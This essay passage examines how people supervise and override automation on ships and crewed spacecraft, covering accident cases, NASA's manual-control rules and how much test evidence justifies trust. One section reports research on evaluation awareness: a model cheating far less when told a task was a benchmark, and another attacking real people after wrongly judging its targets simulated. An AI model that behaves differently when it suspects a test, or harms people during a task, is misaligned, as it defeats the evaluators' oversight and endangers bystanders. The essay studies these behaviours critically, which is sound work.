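People are poor at supervising automation that seldom needs them. Their minds drift, as Wróbel and colleagues note, and they lose track of what is around the ship. Alarms are meant to compensate, but a crew can stop noticing them. On Manawanui, an electronic chart alarm began sounding more than two and a half minutes before the ship ran aground, and the recorder picked up no one on the bridge mentioning it. On the McCain, months of false steering alarms had made it easy for the crew to believe that the steering had really failed.

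Officers' skills fade more slowly. Automation takes over the routine encounters in which they learn to judge distances and turns, and leaves them to handle the ones it can't. After a few years of empty bridges in mid-ocean, the officer who answers the alarm could face a harder case with less practice.

The two naval accidents are not evidence of this, because the crews had never properly learned to use their equipment. The McCain's helmsman had steered the ship on his own only six times. On Manawanui, neither the captain nor the officer supervising the watch held the qualification required for that ship. The Chief of Navy said in NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) that the navy's ships have so little in common that sailors must adapt to new procedures each time they change ships.

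Practice helps with both problems, and the Naval Safety Command advises bridge teams to rehearse possible failures often. An hour of hand steering in calm conditions trains only the last of the five steps, which neither crew reached in time. A better drill would begin with an unexpected alarm and require the officer to find out which system is controlling the rudder.

### Why off is not a safe state

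A factory robot is usually harmless once it stops moving, but a ship whose navigation system stops carries on at the same speed with nobody steering. Stopping the engines as well makes the ship much harder to steer, because a rudder works best in the stream of water from the propeller. A large ship can still coast for a mile or more. Even a centred rudder, the closest thing a ship has to neutral, started the McCain turning towards the tanker, because the helmsman had been correcting for the current.

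The officer on Manawanui shut down the engines 24 seconds after the ship struck. "So now we've got nothing," the captain said. The crew had only the bow thrusters left, small propellers that push the bow sideways, while the sea kept pushing the ship onto the reef. Still, shutting down the engines earlier might have softened the impact, because they were driving the ship at the reef, so a shutdown is occasionally better than leaving the engines running.

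A usable fallback state therefore keeps the ship moving under control, and how it does so depends on where the ship is. In open sea, the ship can slow down, hold a course that others can predict, keep out of the way of traffic and call the crew. Slowing down gives the crew more time to respond. If one of the two ships in the example drops to nine knots, they close at 27 knots and take 8.9 minutes to cover the four miles between them instead of 6.7. The real gain is smaller, because a large ship takes several minutes to lose speed. If the failure has disabled the radar and cameras, the software can no longer avoid traffic, and warning other ships becomes more urgent. The McCain's crew never announced their steering problem by radio, and the NTSB found that this left the tanker's master without information he needed to avoid the collision.

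A ship has fewer choices in a channel because it cannot safely stop in traffic. It does better to continue slowly, just fast enough to steer, to a place chosen in advance where it can leave the traffic or anchor. Anchoring also takes preparation. On Manawanui, the officer called for the anchors 42 seconds before the ship struck, and the crew dropped them about four minutes after. The safest plan is therefore to have an officer on the bridge before the ship enters the channel.

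A ship that loses its engines in a storm tends to swing side-on to the waves, where it rolls most heavily, and the wind may carry it ashore. The cruise ship Viking Sky faced this danger in 2019 after its engines shut down automatically. The usual fallback is to keep the bow pointed nearly into the waves at just enough speed to steer, which takes power, a working rudder and constant small corrections. If the storm has pushed the software outside its operational envelope, the crew cannot rely on it to make those corrections. They have to take over before the storm arrives, and a forecast usually gives them a day or more to do so.

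## Manual control aboard crewed spacecraft

NASA requires more manual control on crewed spacecraft than IMO requires on autonomous ships. A ship's officers must be able to override the software, while astronauts must also be able to fly their craft by hand to anywhere it can go. Unlike the MASS Code, NASA also allows for cases where taking control away from a computer would be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

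The rules are in NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), which sets the technical requirements for human-rating, the process of certifying that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. The rules apply to spacecraft that NASA builds and to commercial spacecraft that fly its missions. NASA copied them from an older document without changing their substance, so they are not a response to recent AI.

### The right to override

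Under NASA's Requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to override "higher level software control and automation". NASA's examples are the software starting an abort, changing the spacecraft's configuration or switching modes. If a faulty sensor triggers an abort, the crew can stop the spacecraft from turning back.

The crew may override the software only when the change to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophic event, which includes the death or permanent disability of anyone aboard. For example, if a capsule's escape engines have just fired to pull it away from a failing rocket, a crew that cancelled the escape would be left without thrust beside an explosion. At such moments the software may keep control even if the crew disagree. This exception applies because the crew could not survive the handover, whether or not the software has better judgement than they do.

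The programme agrees the boundaries of this exception with NASA's Technical Authorities, officials whose funding and line of command are separate from the programme's, and records them in the certification plan, so the spacecraft's builder does not set them alone. This is a sensible safeguard, but if the computer enforces the lockout, it has to detect the dangerous moment in flight. A computer that has lost track of where it is could lock the crew out when they most need to take over.

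NASA's wording is more realistic than the MASS Code's call for takeovers "without risk", but it gives designers more room to argue that a particular handover is too dangerous to allow.

### The right to fly

Under NASA's Requirement 4.5.1, the crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points). Guidance software works out where the craft should go, and flight control software works out which engines or thrusters to fire to get it there. The most robust design gives the crew an independent flight control system. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass guidance and give their own instructions to the existing flight control system. Choosing from a menu of destinations set by the guidance software does not count as manual control.

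The exception covers the atmospheric part of the ascent from Earth, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres). A rocket there has to stay on a narrow path or risk breaking up or overheating. A pilot with a control stick could only follow the path that guidance had already calculated, so NASA sees nothing to gain from manual control. The crew give up less here than under the override exception, because the physical limits on the rocket already left them no other path to choose. The requirement also doesn't apply when the spacecraft can't be steered, such as when a capsule is descending under parachutes.

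Aborts during ascent show how NASA divides authority when there is very little time. The spacecraft must start an abort automatically if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because people would react too slowly. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start one too, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

NASA assumes that both software and people can make mistakes. The standard states that it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior" in complex software, so it requires a way to limit the damage if the software does something dangerous. The craft must also survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even when something else has already failed. The McCain accident began with one such action, an accidental transfer of the steering.

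Pilots need to know where the craft is going to steer it, so the standard also requires displays, video, instruments or windows, tested in a cockpit. Test pilots rate the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). An undamaged spacecraft must score 3 or better.

Software provides much of this ability to take over. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, part of the agency's software handbook, lists crew override and manual flight among 14 software-related requirements. IMO wants a ship's override to be independent of the systems it controls, whereas NASA's minimum lets the pilot's commands pass through the same flight control system that the automation uses. That minimum protects the crew against bad guidance but not against a failure of the flight control system.

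### Armstrong's takeover

The most famous manual landing in spaceflight was of this minimum kind. On 20 July 1969, the guidance computer on Apollo 11's lunar module was steering Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin towards a field of boulders beside a large crater. The computer displayed an angle, and Armstrong could see the targeted landing site by looking through a scale on his window at that angle. He could have moved the target with the hand controller, and the computer would have steered to the new one. Under today's standard, that alone would not count as manual control, because the computer would still have determined the path.

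At about 150 metres he selected a mode that let him set the module's attitude with the hand controller and its rate of descent with a switch. Each click of the switch changed the rate by one foot per second. The computer still fired the thrusters and adjusted the main engine to carry out his commands. He flew past the boulders and landed a little over two minutes later, with less than a minute's fuel left.

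Unlike the crews of Manawanui and the McCain, Armstrong could see the problem, knew which mode the computer was in and had practised the landing many times. The computer was working properly, but it was steering to a bad landing site because it could not detect boulders. A modern lander with sensors that map the ground might well have avoided them, so the landing is better evidence for keeping an independent check aboard than for the claim that people fly better than computers.

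In all six Apollo landings, the commander flew the final descent by hand. None tried the fully automatic landing mode, so nobody knows how many of the six landings it would have completed. The claim that backup manual controls "had to" be used in all six is therefore too strong. It appears in *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece critical of Starship in The Space Review, which attributes it to the NASA Inspector General's findings.

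### The dispute over the Starship lander

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship to carry astronauts between lunar orbit and the Moon's surface. On 10 March 2026, NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published report IG-26-004 on this lander and the one Blue Origin is developing. ArcaMax quotes the report's finding that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company is "meeting the intent" of the manual control requirement. The exception for ascent from Earth can't resolve this disagreement, because the astronauts will travel to lunar orbit in NASA's Orion capsule and board the lander there.

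NASA's own tracking showed the risk getting worse, as SpacePolicyOnline.com reported in *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). Time is a large part of the problem, because changes are slow and expensive after the critical design review, when a design should be settled enough to build. The Inspector General warned that without an agreement by then, automation could become the only way to land, and that SpaceX, to protect the schedule, might ask NASA to waive the requirement. When the auditors finished their work, the review was planned for August 2026, according to New Space Economy.

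NASA has granted SpaceX such a waiver before, for the Crew Dragon capsule. SpaceX first wanted only touchscreens with a limited set of flight commands, while NASA wanted something like a joystick, according to an account quoted in *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), a post on the blog The Silicon Graybeard. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working for SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that let the crew fly the capsule from the touchscreens. Doug Hurley did so near the space station on the first crewed flight, in 2020. Dragon's crews therefore have some manual control under the waiver, though less than the full requirement calls for.

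The Inspector General points out that SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before putting people in the capsule. Starship won't have a comparable record of landing on the Moon. A Dragon that has trouble approaching the station can also back away and try again the next day, but a lander close to the surface has to land or climb back to orbit before its fuel runs out. NASA has agreed to look for lessons in the Dragon waiver, and I expect the main one to be how much the case for the waiver relied on those cargo flights.

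SpaceX's best argument for automation is that its Dragon capsule already docks itself and its rockets land themselves. Greenwood (2026) reported in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that in November 2026, SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage in the arms of its launch tower after 14 orbits. Impressively, the booster's guidance system on the same flight detected that the booster was out of position for a catch and diverted it towards the Gulf. However, a crewed lunar lander has no sea to divert to, and a hillside on the Moon is a far less well-known target than a launch tower in Texas.

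The terrain near the lunar south pole strengthens the arguments both for and against manual control. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports slopes of up to 20 degrees there, while NASA requires the lander to tolerate a slope of 8 degrees. Starship stands 52 metres tall, with the crew at the top, and might tip over after touching down. Sensors can probably measure an 8-degree slope from the air better than an astronaut can judge it by eye. But if the sensors misread dust or a shadow, a pilot may be the only one to notice. A sensible design might let the software handle the precise flying and let the crew choose another site or abort the landing, but NASA would not accept those options alone as manual control.

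NASA also couldn't send anyone to rescue the crew if the landing went wrong. Its safety threshold for the first two landings allows about a 1-in-40 risk of losing the crew during lunar operations, and New Space Economy reports that current estimates put Starship within that limit. NASA's human-rating standard cautions that such estimates rest on assumptions and can't alone show that a system is safe. The estimates are particularly weak for a vehicle that has never landed on the Moon.

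### What has changed since March

The dispute was still open on 18 May, when the NASA Office of Inspector General described it again in *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*. Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced a settlement since. November's catch makes SpaceX's landing software more credible but does not show whether a crew could take over from it.

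The planned test flights may not show this either. NASA will require an uncrewed Starship to land on the Moon before astronauts do, which will test the automation but not the takeover. Artemis III, once meant to be the first crewed landing, is now a 2027 rehearsal in Earth orbit, and its astronauts will not enter Starship after docking, according to jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won't fly?*. Under that plan, the first crew to fly Starship manually in space could be the one trying to land it on the Moon.

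Simulators will have to fill much of the gap. Creech's presentation *NASA's Human Landing System* lists "crew-in-the-loop testing", in which people operate the controls, among SpaceX's development work. The Space Review reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, worried in 2025 that Starship's delays would leave astronauts too little time to train on its controls. Chinese astronauts already practise overriding the automatic touchdown in a simulator of their lander, Lanyue, and engineers use their feedback to improve the design, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday issue 276*. It is right to collect pilots' feedback this early, because changing a cockpit costs much less before it is built.

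As of March, Blue Origin had not made its key decisions on manual control, so it had no dispute with NASA on the point. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that NASA will not choose between the two landers until testing makes the choice obvious. This gives the agency some leverage, because with only one lander it would be under much more pressure to accept whatever controls came with it.

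### Flying Orion by hand

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon and back on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the Orion capsule. While still in Earth orbit, they tested its manual controls by steering towards and away from their rocket's spent upper stage to judge how precisely the capsule responded. Simulators can predict this response, but confirming the prediction requires a flight with real thrusters and a real target.

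NASA cancelled a later manual flying session. The mission could do without it because software flies Orion for most of the journey. This also makes such sessions easy to drop from a crowded schedule, and each cancellation leaves NASA with less evidence of how the spacecraft handles.

Even a full programme of these tests would have answered only part of the question, because the astronauts knew when they would take over and the automation was working normally when they did. As with drills at sea, a harder test would begin with an unannounced fault, probably in a simulator, since few people would accept the risk on a flight to the Moon.

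### Thrusters that nobody could stop

On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, its thrusters began firing and turned the station, which had seven people aboard. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a brief software failure that had triggered a command to move the module away, although it was already firmly attached.

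The crew could not switch off Nauka's thrusters. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, later explained that the module could receive commands only directly from a ground station in Russia, and the space station would not pass over one for about 70 minutes. Controllers fired thrusters elsewhere on the space station and on a docked cargo ship to push against the module. The space station turned about one and a half times before Nauka's thrusters stopped, possibly because they had run out of propellant. Controllers took about 45 minutes to regain full control of the space station's orientation.

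NASA said the crew were never in danger, and the station turned slowly, at about half a degree per second at most. A faster spin could have strained the structure or the solar panels long before the station passed over Russia. Everyone wanted a shutdown in this case, although turning off a ship's systems while it is under way does not necessarily make it safe.

Armstrong had a working control and a few minutes to use it. The space station's commander may even use physical force to protect the crew, but had no way to command the Nauka module, which accepted commands only from the ground. The controllers in Moscow, who understood Nauka best, had to wait until it came within range of a ground station.

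To address a similar danger, NASA's standard requires that when an uncrewed craft manoeuvres near a crewed one, the crew can at least tell it to hold, continue or back away. Nauka shows why a stop command should keep working after docking, for as long as the visitor's thrusters can fire. The standard also prohibits a spacecraft from depending on communication with Earth for any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA calls this "autonomous" operation, but the IMO uses the word differently. In NASA's sense, a craft that astronauts fly by hand with the radio off is fully autonomous.

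### Too far away for mission control

Nauka was a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, and its controllers had to wait for a radio link. Near Mars, they would have to wait even with a perfect link, because radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the delay depends only on distance.

| Where the spacecraft is | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Shortest wait for a reply |
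|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | About 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | About 400 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |

In an emergency, the last column is the relevant one, because the news has to reach Earth and the command has to travel back. If *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light and *t* the time controllers need to decide, help from Earth takes at least 2*d*/*c* + *t* to arrive. If help must arrive within two minutes and controllers need 30 seconds to decide, the signals have 90 seconds for the round trip, so the spacecraft can be at most 13.5 million kilometres away. That is about 35 times as far as the Moon but only a quarter of the way to Mars at its closest.

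Apollo 11 shows how a communication delay could affect a crew. About seven minutes before touchdown, the landing computer raised an alarm that neither astronaut recognised. The computer was overloaded, but it was dropping less important tasks to keep the essential ones running. Controllers in Houston worked out that the landing could continue and told the crew within half a minute. If Earth had been as far away as it is from Mars at its closest, their answer would have arrived about 45 seconds before touchdown. With Mars at its farthest, it would have arrived more than half an hour after the crew had landed or crashed.

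Even at the Moon, the signal delay is too long for controllers on Earth to steer a lander in the last moments before touchdown. A lander descending at one metre per second drops 2.6 metres between sending a picture and receiving a command based on it. Controllers can still advise a crew on an alarm or tell them to abandon a landing if they see the trouble early enough.

Controllers on Earth can still provide some oversight of a distant spacecraft. They can check a flight plan the day before an engine burn, test a software update before sending it, and study afterwards why the computer acted as it did. This is much like a master approving a ship's route in advance. But if a manoeuvre starts to go wrong near Mars, someone or something aboard has to stop it, because Earth is too far away to intervene in time.

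Mission control now supplies much of the expertise that manual control requires, with specialists watching each major system around the clock. A crew of four or six could not match that expertise, so the crew, who can override the software, may understand it less well than the specialists, who can only watch. The crew would need controls they can work without a specialist's advice.

At times, a crew at Mars would be without even delayed advice from Earth. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and NASA stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for around two weeks because the Sun can corrupt the commands. A relay satellite placed well to one side of the Sun could keep the link open, but the signals would have farther to travel.

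## What evidence would justify trusting the system

A crew near Mars would depend on their software far more than a ferry crew does, because nobody else could correct it in time. This dependence is close to what researchers mean by trust. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. That willingness is reasonable when the other party is trustworthy, and they divided trustworthiness in people into ability, benevolence and integrity.

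Trust between people depends partly on benevolence, which an autopilot lacks, so Lee and See adapted the idea of trust to automation in 2004. In their account, people judge a system by how well it performs, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. They aimed for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do, so more trust is better only when people trust the system too little.

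A master who can stop a bad manoeuvre in time doesn't need to trust the software as much. When the bridge is empty, the ship lacks that protection until someone takes back control, so the owner needs better evidence about the software before sending the officer below.

### Too much trust and too little

In 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the autopilot had been steering by an estimated position ever since. The ship had a second, working positioning system, but the officers did not compare the two. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a set of slides on Aalberg's doctoral research in Norway, uses the accident as an example of over-trust, or relying on a system for more than it can do.

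Under-trust leads people to ignore or switch off equipment that would have helped them. The captain of the McCain, for example, gave up a safeguard after months of false alerts. Aalberg uses a weaker example, the container ship NCL Salten, which ran aground near Trondheim in May 2025. Police believe its bridge watch alarm, which is meant to detect when an officer has fallen asleep, was not on. Aalberg admits that nobody knows why, so distrust may not have been the reason.

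Sometimes it is hard to tell which of the two a crew is showing. Aalberg and his colleagues spent nine days on highly automated Norwegian car ferries and interviewed about 30 crew members. The ferries' auto-crossing system follows a set route but cannot avoid traffic. Near the dock it sounds an alarm for someone to take over, and if nobody does, it stops the ferry and holds it in place. The written procedure required officers to take over at any alarm, but in fog some let the alarm sound and the ferry stop so that they could study their surroundings before docking.

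Aalberg leaves open whether this was skill or a drift into unsafe habits, but it was probably both. The officers understood exactly what the system would do and used it to reduce their workload. But they were getting used to ignoring an alarm, and they had turned an emergency stop into a routine manoeuvre with no backup if it failed.

### What 1,009 officers wrote

In 2023, nearly 7,000 seafarers on Norwegian ships answered a survey about automation. They included 2,016 bridge officers, 1,009 of whom also wrote comments. In a study published in 2026, Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, analysed these comments with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

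Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) lists the 12 topics they found, with comments from the officers. Many concern the equipment's reliability, backup systems, manual override and performance in bad weather. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that other ships use. Other topics concern people, including crew numbers, training and emergencies. One officer asked, "Who will evacuate passengers?" Aalberg was surprised by how many were most worried about losing their skills.

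On a scale from 1 to 5, the bridge officers' trust in the automation they already had averaged 4.08, while trust in increased autonomy averaged only 2.19 among all the seafarers. Different groups answered different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure, but it suggests that people can rely on a system every day and still doubt a more autonomous one.

Professional pride may explain some of the officers' doubt about autonomy. After Aalberg adjusted for age, experience, ship type and other factors, trust in autonomy was 21% lower for each extra point of professional commitment. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), he argues that officers may fear that autonomy will displace seamanship. They could still be right about safety, since the most committed officers may also have thought hardest about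 what can go wrong.

The survey's answers date from 2023, before the MASS Code and the newest products, and describe expectations about ships that few of the officers can have sailed on. About half of the bridge officers wrote nothing, and those who did write may have had stronger opinions. A topic model identifies the subjects people raise but not whether they are right. The survey is therefore good evidence of whether officers trust these systems but weak evidence of whether the systems are trustworthy, though its list of worries would be a sensible starting point for a test programme.

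Officers on the ferries came to trust the automation gradually, by checking whether it did what they would have done. This is a reasonable test because other ships also need to predict what a vessel will do. Some captains told Aalberg that ferries in their waters customarily wait for large cruise ships, even when the collision regulations give the ferry priority, so software that followed the regulations exactly could surprise other crews. But the test can mislead, since a system may handle a hundred crossings as a captain would and then fail to detect a kayak.

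### Performance figures and who produced them

Measured performance should settle some of these worries, but little performance data is public. Pedersen reported a safety improvement with Orca AI at Seaspan but gave no numbers, and the improvement is hard to attribute to the software's lookout. Besides reviewing the recordings with captains, his team praised those who did exceptionally well and, according to The Maritime Executive, took the data to local harbour pilots whose decisions had contributed to the risk. Good coaching could have produced much of the benefit. The benefit is still a good reason to buy the system, but it is weak evidence that the system could keep watch alone.

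In 2022, Avikus's software steered the gas carrier Prism Courage for about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage from the Gulf of Mexico to South Korea, and the company reported that the software had avoided other ships about 100 times. Two classification societies, ABS and the Korean Register, monitored the trial. The count doesn't show how many collisions the software prevented, because an officer would have turned for the same ships and many of them might have passed safely anyway. It also leaves out how often the crew had to step in, which matters more if the bridge is to be left empty.

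A more useful study would compare similar ships on the same routes, with and without the system, and count close encounters per thousand hours at sea. It would also report missed vessels and false alarms, because a system can reduce one by producing more of the other. One of the Norwegian officers wanted competent outsiders to assess safety and look critically at what the companies propose. That is a fair demand, since the figures so far come from companies that make or use the products.

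### How many clean voyages are enough

When a system completes *n* voyages without a serious failure, statisticians calculate how high its failure rate could be before such a record became implausible. The rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails once in a thousand voyages will usually complete its first hundred without a failure.

If every voyage has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, and the voyages are independent, the probability of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time:

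(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an owner therefore needs about 30,000 voyages without a failure.

How long that takes depends on the ship. The table is based on four ferries that together make 120 crossings a day, and 100 ore carriers that each make eight ocean passages a year. These are round numbers for illustration.

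| Clean voyages | Upper bound on failure rate | Time for four ferries | Time for 100 ore carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2.5 days | 4.5 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 25 days | 3.75 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250 days | 37.5 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6.8 years | 375 years |

The ferries look much easier to test, but they also need a much lower failure rate. At 120 crossings a day, one serious failure per 10,000 crossings would mean one every 83 days, which no operator could accept. To show that serious failures happen less than once in ten years, the ferries would need about 30 years without one. Any service with a steady timetable would likewise need a failure-free period about three times as long as the interval it is trying to demonstrate.

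A good system can also fail this test through bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 voyages, a tenth of the limit the owner needs to show, it has about a 26% chance of at least one serious failure in 30,000 voyages. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the owner would need a total of about 47,000 voyages with no second failure.

Testing dangerous situations directly is much quicker. Suppose a difficult crossing encounter occurs on one voyage in 100 and is the only thing that can cause a serious failure. To keep the serious failure rate below 1 in 10,000 voyages, the system has to fail in fewer than one such encounter in 100. Running 300 tests of that encounter without a failure would show this, and a simulator could do it in about a day. But the owner has to trust the simulator and the estimate of how often the encounter occurs, and believe that the list of dangers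 omits nothing important.

The number of tests still matters. If a system passed all 55 scenarios of the kind that Robosys ran at MARIN, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 19. That bound would hold only if the scenarios were a random sample of real traffic, but engineers normally choose scenarios to cover particular situations.

### Why a clean record can mislead

**Software updates.** The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, but an update can change it. If the ferries in the table receive new software every 30 days, each version makes only 3,600 crossings, which supports a bound of about 1 in 1,200. An owner may reasonably carry over older evidence when an update only changes the colour of a display. This is harder to justify for a retrained perception network, which may improve on average but get worse at recognising a particular kind of boat. Re-running a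 fixed set of tests after every update catches some of these losses, provided the tests include the affected kind of boat.

A long safety record may contain little evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of 30,000 clean crossings took place in thick fog, the record contains only 300 foggy crossings, and the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is 1 in 100. If the crew always steer in fog, the record contains no evidence of how the software would perform. *Autonomous ships are on the horizon*, a 2024 article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, argued that trained systems may end up guessing in situations unlike their training data, and that people had no good way to tell how certain the system was. SINTEF wanted an AI system to handle every situation it might meet. No human officer meets that standard, so a more realistic goal is a system that has been tested across a defined range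 of conditions and reliably warns when it reaches the limits of that range.

An accident-free voyage with an officer on the bridge is evidence of how well the officer and the software work together. If the officer corrected the software twice on the way, a count of accidents would miss both corrections. An owner who wants to run the ship with no one on the bridge has to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it. Some interventions will prove unnecessary, but the owner should not be the only one who decides which.

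**Identical software.** Ships running the same program share its faults, so a hundred of them don't provide a hundred independent trials. A fault that depends only on the date, for example, would affect either every ship or none on any given day. If each ship makes one voyage a day for 300 days, the fleet completes 30,000 voyages but tests only 300 dates, and the upper bound on this fault's probability is 1 in 100 per day. Most faults are not so perfectly shared, so the fleet's record is worth somewhere between 300 and 30,000 independent trials.

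A fault in shared software could also stop a hundred navigation systems in the same minute, whereas human officers make mistakes on different ships at different times. A remote operations centre staffed for two emergencies would then face a hundred. The average failure rate doesn't measure this risk.

### When the system suspects a test

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves in service as it did in testing. An autopilot does, but a general AI model can notice signs that it is being tested and change its behavior in response, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness. The evidence for this comes from general models doing computer tasks, not from ship systems.

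The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Since it was in fact being tested, the important question is whether considering this changed its behavior.

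Anthropic has looked for such changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the company's method, which uses tools that read some of the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and three earlier models did so in 32% to 36%.

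The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. This is a serious gap. A model that suspects a test might check its work twice, which would be a minor distortion. But it might also avoid a shortcut that it would take in ordinary use, and the test results would then overstate how well it behaves.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points to the second possibility. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards against misuse. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line made little difference to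 the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the same pattern held more widely, though, tests that a model recognised as tests would understate its rate of cheating about fivefold, and running more of them would not correct the error. Thirty thousand clean simulated voyages would then put a limit on how often the model misbehaves in simulators, but the owner would still not know how it behaves at sea.

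A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The shipboard equivalent would be a general model that mistook a real distress call for an exercise.

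Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. They are right, because a model that misbehaves in a simulator has shown that it can misbehave. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since the model may have recognised the simulator.

Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. An assessor could check this by comparing a model's behavior in the same scenario with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, but using many more scenarios and ones in which people's safety is at stake. Records from real voyages would be a further check, starting with tasks in which a mistake does little harm. For example, a general model could propose routes for the master to approve long before anyone let it steer the ship.

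## Handing over a weapon as a sign of trust

A sidearm is a weapon that a person wears, usually a pistol and in earlier centuries a sword. It gives an officer some force to use when people stop following orders, and it marks the wearer as someone entitled to give them. In 1912, as the Titanic's crew lowered lifeboat 14, Fifth Officer Harold Lowe fired his pistol along the ship's side to warn off people who seemed about to jump in. He hit nobody, but the shots worked because the people on deck believed the next one might hit them.

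A pistol does not give an officer the same power over software as over people. Nobody can threaten an autopilot, and an officer who shoots the console of a more capable system may destroy controls that the crew need. Still, giving up a weapon is a familiar gesture of trust, and people may want to use it with a ship's AI. The commander might lay down a pistol, or the AI might hand over some means of harming the crew. Whether either gesture should change anyone's mind depends on what the giver could still do afterwards.

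### Swords, a survival pistol and the right to use force

The historical examples show less trust than they seem to. After the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797, Spanish officers handed their swords to Horatio Nelson on the deck of a ship he had just captured. They did so to acknowledge defeat and had no choice about trusting him. The Union general Ulysses Grant came closer to showing trust at Appomattox in 1865, when his terms let Confederate officers keep their sidearms. But the same terms made their army hand over its rifles and artillery, so the pistols could do him little harm. The Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee, never offered Grant his sword, and Grant later called the story that Lee had done so "the purest romance".

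Soviet planners packed a pistol in the Soyuz survival kit to scare off "wolves, bears, tigers, etc." if a capsule came down in the wilderness, according to The Appendix's *Inside the Cosmonaut Survival Kit* (2013). A later model, the TP-82, had three barrels and fired flares, birdshot and solid slugs. Simpson, in *Soviet Cosmonauts Carried a Shotgun Into Space*, says the kits included it from 1982 to 2006, though other accounts start in 1986. The gun had little to do with command, except that "the Soyuz commander controls its use," as the astronaut Mike Foale, who trained with it, said in an interview that The Truth About Guns quotes.

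The space writer James Oberg campaigned against the gun, arguing that, given recent psychological problems in space crews, it might be "an invitation to a future disaster", as Gizmodo reports. By 2014, according to Universe Today, the pistol was still on the official kit list, but a Russian committee met before every mission to "vote to remove it for this specific flight". This let officials remove a hazard while keeping the right to put it back, and no cosmonaut gave up the gun as a gesture to the others.

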